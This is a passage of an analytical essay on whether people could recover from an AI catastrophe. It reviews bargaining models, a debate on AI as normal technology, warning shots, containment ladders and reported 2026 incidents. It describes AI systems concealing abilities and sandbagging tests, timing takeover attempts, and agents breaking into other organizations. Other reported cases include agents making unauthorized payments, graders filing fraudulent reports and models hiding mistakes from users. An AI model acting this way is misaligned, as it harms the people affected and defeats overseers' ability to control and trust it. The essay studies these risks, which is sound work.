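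He concludes that the case for human disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become radically more capable than people and pursue unlimited goals, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect. But he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. His paper is a useful check on Carlsmith's fifth step because "disempowerment" covers both futures in which people could rebuild and futures in which they could not.

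### Survivors and the AI's continued existence

Yudkowsky would count alignment as solved if a powerful AI left any survivors. This very low standard suits his purpose, which is to show how far people are from meeting even that. But survival is not enough for recovery. Ten thousand people on a remote island might live safely for centuries without regaining any of the three things that recovery requires. Their population and output would be far below the earlier path, and they would govern themselves only until the AI had a use for the island.

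Whether survivors could recover depends on whether the AI would continue to exist after the catastrophe and whether it would actively suppress them, by destroying what they rebuilt or controlling what they did. People often treat these as one question. Copying, error correction and independence from human workers are reasons to expect an AI to last, but they are little evidence that it would suppress survivors, since it could last for millions of years and have no interest in people.

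AISafety.info argues that an AI could make recovery impossible even if it ignored people. If its industry kept growing, it might cover the land with data centers and power plants, capture the sunlight, or heat the planet beyond what people could survive. Such an AI would resemble the settlers in Australia, who prevented recovery mainly by taking and keeping the land. It would not be a persistent adversary in the strict sense, because it would not be trying to stop anyone from rebuilding.

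A rough calculation shows how quickly waste heat from an AI's industry might build up. The world now uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), nearly all of which ends up as heat. Suppose an AI's industry started at that level, stayed on Earth and doubled its energy use every year. After six years, its waste heat would be about 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the total warming effect of human activity on the Earth's energy balance so far. After about twelve and a half years, it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Slower growth would delay this, and an AI could avoid it by moving its industry into space or limiting its growth.

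As an AI grows stronger, it should have less reason to suppress people, because they become less of a threat, but its neglect should harm them more, because it would use more of the land, energy and materials they need. People could recover under a surviving AI only if it stopped regarding them as dangerous and left them enough to live on and rebuild with. It might stop regarding them as dangerous as it became more powerful, but leaving them enough would require either a limit on what it wanted or some reason to spare them.

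## Whether an AI would gain from preventing recovery

Premise 4 is that a misaligned AI would have reason to use its power against human recovery. But suppressing people takes resources, and people who are free to work produce things that an AI might want to take or buy. Several philosophers and economists have modelled these incentives. Most of their models are about whether an AI would attack people in the first place, but the same incentives would affect how it treated survivors who began to rebuild.

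### Why an AI and humanity might fight

Goldstein (2025) notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that most conflicts never become wars, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. But he uses the bargaining model that Fearon applied to states to argue that deals between people and AI systems would be unusually likely to fail. The two sides might misjudge each other's strength, their relative power might shift quickly, and they might have no shared sense of where to stop once fighting began.

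Misjudging the odds of winning a war can rule out a deal. Suppose an AI and humanity dispute resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 and leave the rest to the winner. If both sides think the odds are even, each expects 40 from fighting, so any split that gives both more than 40 is better than war. But if the AI thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and people think they have a 60% chance, the AI expects 56 and people expect 48. These add up to 104, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

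Goldstein gives many reasons to expect such disagreement. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war, and there would be no earlier war between people and AI systems to learn from. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm an AI. People might also assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so see nothing to negotiate about. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that if people would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI may gain by concealing its abilities and performing badly on tests, even if its goals are good.

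Shifts in power create a commitment problem. AI systems keep improving, sometimes in sudden jumps, so people might expect an AI to demand better terms later and might decide to attack it while they still could. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from building a bomb. Some deals would themselves shift power. For example, an AI that agreed to have an off-switch would be much weaker afterwards and would have to trust people not to use it.

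AI systems might be able to solve this problem better than states can. DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. But he is discussing bargaining between AIs, and people might be unable to check whether such a commitment was real.

In Goldstein's account, the AI is the rising power, but after a catastrophe the survivors could be, if they rebuilt their industry and laboratories. The AI would then be in Israel's position, with a reason to strike before its rival became dangerous. This is probably the best support his paper gives for premise 4, though he does not discuss recovery. The argument applies only if the survivors could close some of the gap in power. If the AI were growing faster, it would lose nothing by waiting.

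Goldstein's remaining cause affects how far a war would go. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he argues that enemies limit their wars using *focal points*, obvious lines that each side expects the other to respect. In the Korean War, for example, China and the United States fought each other in Korea but did not attack each other's territory. In Goldstein's illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 if both keep to a limited war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

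Many of the usual limits on warfare might be missing in a war with an AI. The AI might have no civilians or cities that people could spare in exchange for the safety of their own, and some of its data centers might be in the middle of human cities. The war could therefore become total even if neither side wanted that, leaving the survivors with much more to rebuild.

Goldstein's proposals address these causes. To reduce misjudgment, he recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games. To slow shifts in power, he would cap the growth of capabilities and stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. To supply focal points, he suggests separating military AIs from civilian ones, or even giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders. An AI state might make a war easier to limit,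 but it would also make it easier for AI systems to organize one. He also favours trade, and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions, because democracies rarely fight each other.

Goldstein restricts all of this to AIs with roughly human-level power. People do not bargain with the ants whose nests they step on, because they lose almost nothing by crushing them. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein's LessWrong summary of his paper, made the same point by comparing a far stronger AI to a hurricane. In the bargaining example, a much stronger AI might have a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1 of the 100, so it would expect about 98 from fighting. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but it would leave people with 2 at most. The AI in premise 4 has a decisive strategic advantage, so Goldstein's model mostly does not cover it.

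### Four cases of a predatory superintelligence

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) considers AIs beyond that range. He assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants only resources, such as zinc for making paperclips, and asks when it would do better to trade than to steal. He then removes people's protections one at a time.

In his most favourable case, people can still impose sanctions, such as fines or limits on the AI's electricity and computing power. They will punish theft only if doing so harms them less than putting up with the loss. As long as the AI expects to be punished for stealing zinc, it buys the zinc at the market price. People keep what they own and gain from the trade, though they may still tolerate small thefts, as societies tolerate some crime.

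Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move what they can to a rival's territory and the AI's later income falls. A patient AI therefore takes only part of what people produce, without payment, and leaves them enough that they prefer to stay. This requires that people can leave and that the AIs don't agree to treat them equally badly.

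If the AI has no rivals, people cannot leave. Thompson argues that it would still have an interest in their output, for the reason that Mancur Olson gave for autocrats: a ruler who expects to collect taxes for many years loses by ruining the taxpayers. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, and *s* the smaller amount it can steal in each later year, when people have little reason to produce. Let *R* be its yearly revenue if it taxes instead, and let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a unit of income next year compared with one this year. Taxing is at least as good as stealing if

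*R* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *R*. The AI taxes if the later income it would lose by stealing, discounted by one year, is at least as large as the extra it would gain now.

Suppose people produce 100 a year. The AI could take all 100 in the first year and 10 a year after that, or it could tax them 40 a year and leave them 60. Taxing is better for the AI if *δ* is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If *δ* is 0.95, taxing is worth 800 in total and stealing 290. If *δ* is 0.5, stealing is worth 110 and taxing 80, so the AI would take everything. Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that giving AIs only short-term goals to make them safer could backfire, since a powerful AI that ignored the future would have no reason to spare its taxpayers.

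In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no long-term stake in what people produce. People respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI is willing to wait a short time for delivery, it pays in advance for goods not yet made, and people gain from the trade. Otherwise it ignores them, and they keep a bare subsistence. Thompson adapted this case from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. He ranks it as worse for people than rule by a patient monopolist, but in his payoffs people who are paid in advance do as well as they would under enforceable law. The strategy works only if almost everyone holds back production together and the AI does not force them to work.

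Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people have no credible sanctions and no exit, and the AI is impatient. But patience protects people only if their output is the most valuable thing the AI can get from the land and energy they use. If, in the example, the AI could make 50 a year by taking over those resources itself, it would gain from displacing people however patient it was, because 50 a year is better than 40. Thompson replies that the AI would have more valuable things to do than mine zinc. Its own time may be better spent elsewhere, but it could build more machines to do the mining.

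His model of the monopolist also gives people no choices to make, so they pose no danger to it. Suppose the AI's income is 10,000 a year, and letting people run a modern economy creates a 1% chance each year that they build a rival and take all of it. The expected loss in the first year alone is 100, more than the 40 the AI collects in tax. Such an AI would gain by suppressing people, or at least by banning whatever made them dangerous.

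### The case for trade and property

A more hopeful view is that AIs would rather trade with people than rob them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could encourage this. At present an AI company may delete or retrain any AI whose goals it dislikes, so a misaligned AI has little to lose by attacking. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

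One proposal would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract never to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each bargain is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, both sides earn more from 1,667 bargains than from attacking.

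Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and are too optimistic in saying that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. With their numbers, if each bargain is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, and attacking is still better. Trade is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per bargain, which would require very frequent trade or a very patient AI. Peace would also depend on trust, because each side still does best to attack if it expects an attack. The game in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) likewise has one peaceful equilibrium and one in which both sides fight.

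Trade could continue even if AIs were better than people at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour would lose $500 of legal work by spending half an hour on her own taxes. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers. But the argument fails if the AI is short of energy, since people need energy to live and the AI could use it more productively. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would do best to take the energy and let people starve, and that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate.

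Property might protect people who had no useful work to offer. Mohseni reports Robin Hanson's argument that what matters most is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. Proponents add that AIs would want secure property to protect themselves from one another, and that an AI that helped rob humans might worry about being robbed next.

### What people must offer or threaten

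Mohseni replies that trade and law protect people only while the AI needs them or they can hurt it. In his model, an AI that does not care about people will leave them at most a share of resources equal to the share of its output that depends on them plus the share they could destroy if talks failed. Suppose people need 10% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI depends on them for 30% of its output, an acceptable deal is possible. If its dependence falls to 4% and they could destroy 3%, it will leave them at most 7%, which is less than they need. Their power to retaliate also shrinks as the AI's economy grows, because damage that would once have destroyed a tenth of its output would destroy only a hundredth after its output had grown tenfold.

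Being useful may not be enough even before that point. If the AI can buy the same labour from several groups of people, those groups will compete until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, might do well while everyone else did badly. Mohseni compares people's position to that of American horses and mules, whose numbers collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

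He sees the same weakness in the appeal to law. Once people have no power of their own, the law protects them only if whoever enforces it chooses to. Although the AIs need secure property themselves, they could protect one another's property and exclude people's, as colonial courts often did with Indigenous land.

Mohseni assumes, without deriving it from the model, that more capable AIs will need people less and have less to fear from them. He also grants that an AI able to get everything it wants elsewhere might leave people alone. But his reply is strongest when people are trying to recover from a catastrophe, because survivors would have less to sell than people have now and fewer ways to retaliate.

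### Recovery on the AI's terms

If an AI did profit from human output, it would have a reason to let the economy recover. A patient AI would leave people enough to invest, because a larger economy yields more tax. Output could then return to its earlier path, as long as people did not need technology that the AI had banned. The population is less certain to recover, because the AI would gain from an additional person only if that person produced more than the resources they used were worth to the AI.

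Self-government has no such support. Thompson suggests that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax rate, or to a fair hearing before it took anything, because people who feel secure produce more. The AI would still rule, though more mildly. He also says the logic of the taxing AI applies to one that enslaves people, which would feed, educate and heal them if that raised their output. Eastern Europe regained its output under Soviet rule but not its independence. People taxed by an AI could be in that position for much longer, particularly if its rule were locked in.

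The two ways people might protect themselves also conflict. Useful work gives an AI a reason to keep them alive and productive. The power to retaliate gives it a reason to offer better terms, but also to strike before that power grows. An AI that wanted the goods that people produce and feared a human rival would therefore do best to let people work and suppress only what could threaten it, including any independent government.

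## Whether AI failures would be partial and open to correction

An AI that taxes people for centuries, or forbids them to build computers, has already gained a decisive strategic advantage. Some critics doubt that an AI would ever gain one. They expect AI systems to fail often and on a small scale, while people can still switch them off and repair the damage. If they are right, there will be no single decisive defeat, and people will go on learning by trial and error as they have with other technologies.

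### The case for treating AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or a technical breakthrough.

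They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and the adoption of those products. Methods may improve suddenly, but most benefits and harms come with adoption, which is slow. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict cases that nobody has noticed yet.

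Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They would focus on keeping capable systems from gaining much power. In their view, organizations already tend to do this by trusting a system with important decisions only after it has handled less important ones well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. Other branches of engineering offer further protections, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and *least privilege*, which limits each program's access to what its task requires.

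A deceptive AI might behave well until it had gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release, including by examining their models' internals and using other AI systems to detect deception. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might yet show that the true risk is zero.

Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and keep functioning during them. They favour better defences for infrastructure, compulsory reporting of failures, and wide access to AI for defenders. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because one flawed model could bring down everything that relied on it. In the recovery model, resilience would lower *L*, the share of output lost, and raise *g*, the speed of rebuilding. Resilience would lower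 *d*, the continuing damage, only if the defences held against a system that kept attacking.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of these policies, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also leave out military AI, which is a serious gap in an argument about decisive advantages. Armed forces may have the most power to hand over to AI systems and the strongest motive to do it quickly.

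### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, answered the essay point by point. It mainly objects that AI systems will begin to improve AI themselves within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be able to do much of what Narayanan and Kapoor think AI cannot do. Both sides expect the automation of research to increase without a sudden jump, but the AI Futures Project points out that smooth growth can still be too fast for anyone to keep up with.

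They argue that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. They cite surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Much of this use never went through a hospital board or a firm's management. Their scenario also depends on adoption by only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces.

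The surveys count people who consult AI, but consulting AI is different from giving it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still signs the prescription. The point about AI companies is strong, though, because they can use their newest models immediately and with little regulation. Agents that write and run code on a company's own systems also have some power before any customer has tried them.

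The AI Futures writers value monitoring and similar controls as a way to gain time while AI is near human level. They doubt these would work against a far more capable system, which they compare to a national intelligence service rather than an ordinary hacker. Good passwords stop most hackers, but an agency that fears foreign spies must also worry about whether its own staff are loyal. For this reason, they think alignment cannot be neglected.

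The AI Futures writers also reject the idea that speculative risks are a separate class. In early March 2020, Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and people who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because they seldom happen. The first group was right. Their success shows that being unable to calculate a risk is a poor reason to treat it as zero. One case can't show how often alarms prove justified, though, and the AI Futures writers also mention a false alarm, the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet.

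### How the forecasts had held up by late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that chance causes most of the remaining error in such tasks and that people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures writers see no reason for the limit to be at the human level, because human forecasting has improved a good deal since the 1980s. The prediction about persuasion matters more here, since an AI that could talk its overseers into releasing it would defeat many kinds of control.

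The broader claim behind these predictions, that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks, has aged less well. By late 2026 AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* mentions one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which an internal OpenAI model solved. This is only weak evidence about elections, though, because a model can't practice on them the way it can on proofs, which a computer can check in minutes before the model tries again.

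The evidence on AI research is more mixed. According to *Telling the Future*, Anthropic reported that its own models wrote 80% of its new code in May 2026. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists one from August 2026 in which they used two case studies to argue that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Both could be true, because writing code is only part of research.

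The two have also revised some of their views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter in 2026, they write that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a model is still being developed and tested. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as cybersecurity. The admission about development weakens their original argument most, because slow adoption does not protect people from a system that can do harm before anyone has decided to adopt it.

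The forecast of slow economic change has done better. In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that he still expects the transformation to take decades because so much has to happen between a new capability and its effects. Even the critical LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognizable by 2035. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), members of the two camps had already agreed that they expected models to master existing benchmarks by 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Models had mastered many of those benchmarks by late 2026.

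### Why a weak system might attack first

A *warning shot* is a failure that does limited harm and shows people that a greater danger is real. One reason to expect some is that an AI system might attempt a takeover before it was able to succeed. AI systems have uneven abilities, so one that was brilliant at mathematics might misjudge its chances in a war. A system planning a takeover would have to guess how much preparation it needed, and it couldn't wait forever, because its developers might replace it or a rival might act first. The first attack would therefore come from the most overconfident system.

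In a small simulation, 1,000 AI systems each secretly plan a takeover that needs ten years of preparation. Their estimates of the time needed are right on average but have a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds fall between eight and twelve years. If each system attacks once its estimated time has passed, the first attack comes after about three and a half years on average, when it is very likely to fail. With ten systems, the average is about seven years, and with three, it is a little more than eight.

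On this reasoning, warnings should be most common where hostile AI is most common. If hostile systems were rare, people would get fewer warnings but would also have many other AI systems to help them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the systems make independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same mistake, so they might behave more like a single planner. Some systems might also allow for their own errors and wait until they were almost certain to win.

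Rapid progress could reverse this result. For example, an early system might need 100 years to prepare but wrongly estimate that 40 will be enough. If a much better system appeared in year 30 and needed only one year, it would win nine years before the first system made its attempt. The case for expecting early warnings is therefore strongest if AI improves gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and weakest if it improves as fast as the AI Futures Project expects.

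### Whether people would heed a warning

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that there may be warning shots but think people should not count on them. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say the world needed better AI to defend itself.

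People also need to understand a failure in order to correct it. A fire during a rehearsal in 1967 killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the probable cause and changed the design, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers cannot do this, because they train their models without knowing in detail how the models work. When a model misbehaves, they retrain it until it misbehaves less often.

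Their evidence about how society reacts to shocks is also discouraging. Scientists still disagree about whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The possibility alone might have led governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous, but most of it continued. The United States did react forcefully to the attacks of 11 September 2001, in part by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to overthrow. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a shock mostly helps people who have a policy ready.

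Disasters could fail as warnings for different reasons. A pandemic would get everyone's attention, but investigators might never establish whether AI had helped to design the virus. An attack on a power grid would be easier to trace to AI, but the obvious response would be to buy more AI for defence. Generals who saw AI-guided drones win a battle would probably want more of them. If harm grew slowly enough, people might get used to each stage and never react.

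In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are somewhat more hopeful, because they think accidents could persuade the world to ban research on more powerful AI. They cite the Hindenburg fire, which ended the use of passenger airships, and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which slowed the building of reactors. But car accidents kill more than a million people a year, and no country has given up cars. Small accidents are likely but rarely lead to bans. One large enough to convince everybody is less likely, and it might leave too few people to enforce a ban. Cappelen and colleagues also note that none of these lessons has lasted anywhere near a thousand years.

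Their argument implies, uncomfortably, that preventing a smaller disaster could lead to a larger one. In one of their scenarios, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for restrictions, but they do not conclude that developers should let accidents happen.

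### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hundreds of agents had reached the internet during a test and were trying to find out how the test graded them. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, weeks later according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026), or several days later according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

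In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that by 13 May OpenAI agents had taken over two accounts on Hugging Face and begun to probe its servers. Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns, OpenAI's 'rogue agents probed' Hugging Face* reports his view that catching this at the time could have prevented the July attack. He and OpenAI found no evidence that the May activity and the July attack were part of the same operation.

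By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, dating from January to 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and months passed before OpenAI discovered or disclosed them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In June one agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its written reasoning included doubts about whether the download was ethical, but it continued. An automated grader marked some of its answers as correct, which could have rewarded the behaviour. On 26 June another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

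OpenAI responded by tightening security and cutting models off from the live internet during training and testing. It also improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all tests and all reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for success. Forlini reports that in the case of 6 October, one of the AI graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A company that uses AI to supervise AI therefore can't assume that the supervisor is reliable.

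In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's cases had a more ordinary cause, a mistake in setting up tests. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during testing, as CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* notes, and by 9 September it had disclosed four incidents in all. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests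 had been left connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

Narayanan and Kapoor think these events support their view because dangerous behaviour became public while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. They also argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* likewise finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In the cases described here, the agents were trying to complete a task or score well on a test. People contained the failures, and the direct damage was small.

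But an agent that is only trying to get a good score has little reason to resist once the test is over, so these cases can't show how people would fare against a system that planned to persist. The delays are a bad sign, because such a system could have used those weeks or months to copy itself or hide. The published cases also include only failures that somebody discovered, which is a selection problem like the one in the studies of postwar recovery.

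Some of the other cases involved simple versions of abilities a persistent adversary would need. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes models that wrote themselves instructions in notes to conceal mistakes from users, and an unreleased model whose notes contained instructions to ignore its normal constraints. Other models used an internal software repository as a message board to ask one another for missing files. OpenAI found these cases, which counts in favour of its monitoring.

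The incidents had mixed results as warnings. Martin reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a pause or supported the call, while other executives saw no need for one. In an open letter, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others asked for stronger cyberdefences within a "limited window" that might last only months, and presented AI as part of the solution. Platformer found many people who dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt. Development continued, and by October OpenAI had a new flagship model, the successor to the family involved in the cryptocurrency case.

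In November, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Although these are opinions rather than measurements, they suggest that the most dangerous failures may begin inside a company, where outsiders would be less likely to notice them and demand a correction.

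### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to see how much such disagreements matter. They list four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: people ban the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
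- *Oversight*: some powerful systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail. The risk can be estimated by multiplying each safeguard's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has only a 10% chance of working, the risk is about 66%.

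Warning shots would mainly help with bans and oversight. If they raised the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 80% in the first calculation, the total risk would fall from 6.25% to 2.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to all these figures, because there are no similar past events to estimate them from. That criticism of the totals is fair, but the calculation still shows which disagreements would change the answer most.

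"Survival" here also means less than recovery. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. They do not count political rule of the world by an AI that leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Population and output could recover under such an AI, but self-government would not, so the chance of losing self-government for good could be well above 6.25%.

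Cappelen and colleagues think oversight alone is unlikely to save humanity, because it would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. People could repair the safeguard after a failure like those of 2026, so the long-run danger comes from a failure that leaves them unable to repair it.

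## Whether people could defeat an AI that had spread

In August 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems, US congressman Ted Lieu's office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*. A kill switch suits a system that runs in one known place, but an AI that had copied itself onto thousands of computers in many countries would have no capital for an army to occupy and no single place where people could turn it off.

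The Allies could tell that they had defeated Germany in 1945 because its troops obeyed the surrender and the occupiers could see that no German army remained. Victory over an AI that had spread would be much harder to confirm, because one copy might surrender while others carried on, and people searching millions of computers could never be quite sure they had found the last copy. To defeat it, people would have to end the danger by erasing every copy that could start again, or else keep the surviving copies away from the machines and electricity they need to do harm, which would work only for as long as people kept it up.

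### Containment before recovery

Gruetzemacher's plan for such an emergency covers cases where regaining control would take extreme sacrifices but is still possible. People first contain the AI by taking away what it would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Containment only has to stop the AI from acting freely, not destroy it.

Gruetzemacher also separates hostile AI from accidents. AI systems might set off a chain reaction among themselves too fast for people to follow, as trading programs have done in stock-market crashes. Since no AI would be fighting back, he recommends *circuit breakers*, which cut connections automatically, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices plunge. He counts it as an accident, too, if a society slowly becomes so dependent on AI that it can't agree to turn it off. A circuit breaker would probably do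 little about that, because no sudden event would trip it.

A hostile AI would adapt to whatever people did. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a ladder of increasingly severe measures, like the escalation ladders that nuclear strategists drew up during the Cold War. Each step would need approval from more senior officials than the last, and nobody would relax it until they had verified that the danger was gone.

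| Severity | Measures against a hostile AI | Measures in an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off-switches, compulsory human checks |
| Class 1 | Shutting down networks and denying computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| Class 2 | Shutting down power and industry | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries |

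Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would use each class of measure only when the incident threatened to do more damage than the measure would.

The next stage is *neutralization*, which means permanently removing the threat. A contained AI may only be dormant, so restoring power and networks before this stage "essentially resets the clock". The Treaty of Versailles is a fair parallel, since the danger from Germany returned once the Allies stopped enforcing the treaty's limits.

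This is close to premise 1, but Gruetzemacher writes that containing the AI, without removing it, is enough for recovery to begin, although recovery would be much harder. People could leave some measures in place indefinitely, or replace their computers and networks. South Korea recovered in a similar position, while its ally kept a dangerous neighbour in check.

Containing an AI, however, could require people to give up things they need for rebuilding. In the recovery model's main example, output returns to its old path in about 10 years if the damage stops. If containment stops the damage but doing without the internet slows growth during rebuilding from 7% to 4% a year, recovery takes about 26 years. If the emergency shutdown also raises the initial loss from 40% to 60%, recovery takes about 46 years. If growth is no faster than the old trend of 2%, output never returns to its old path.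 Fear of reconnecting machines could therefore prevent a full recovery of output even if the contained AI did nothing.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges large gaps in his plan. He leaves out how people would detect a runaway AI and how they would verify that it was gone, although each step down the ladder depends on that verification. He also says little about cooperation between countries, and no country alone could contain a widely spread AI without acting inside other countries' borders.

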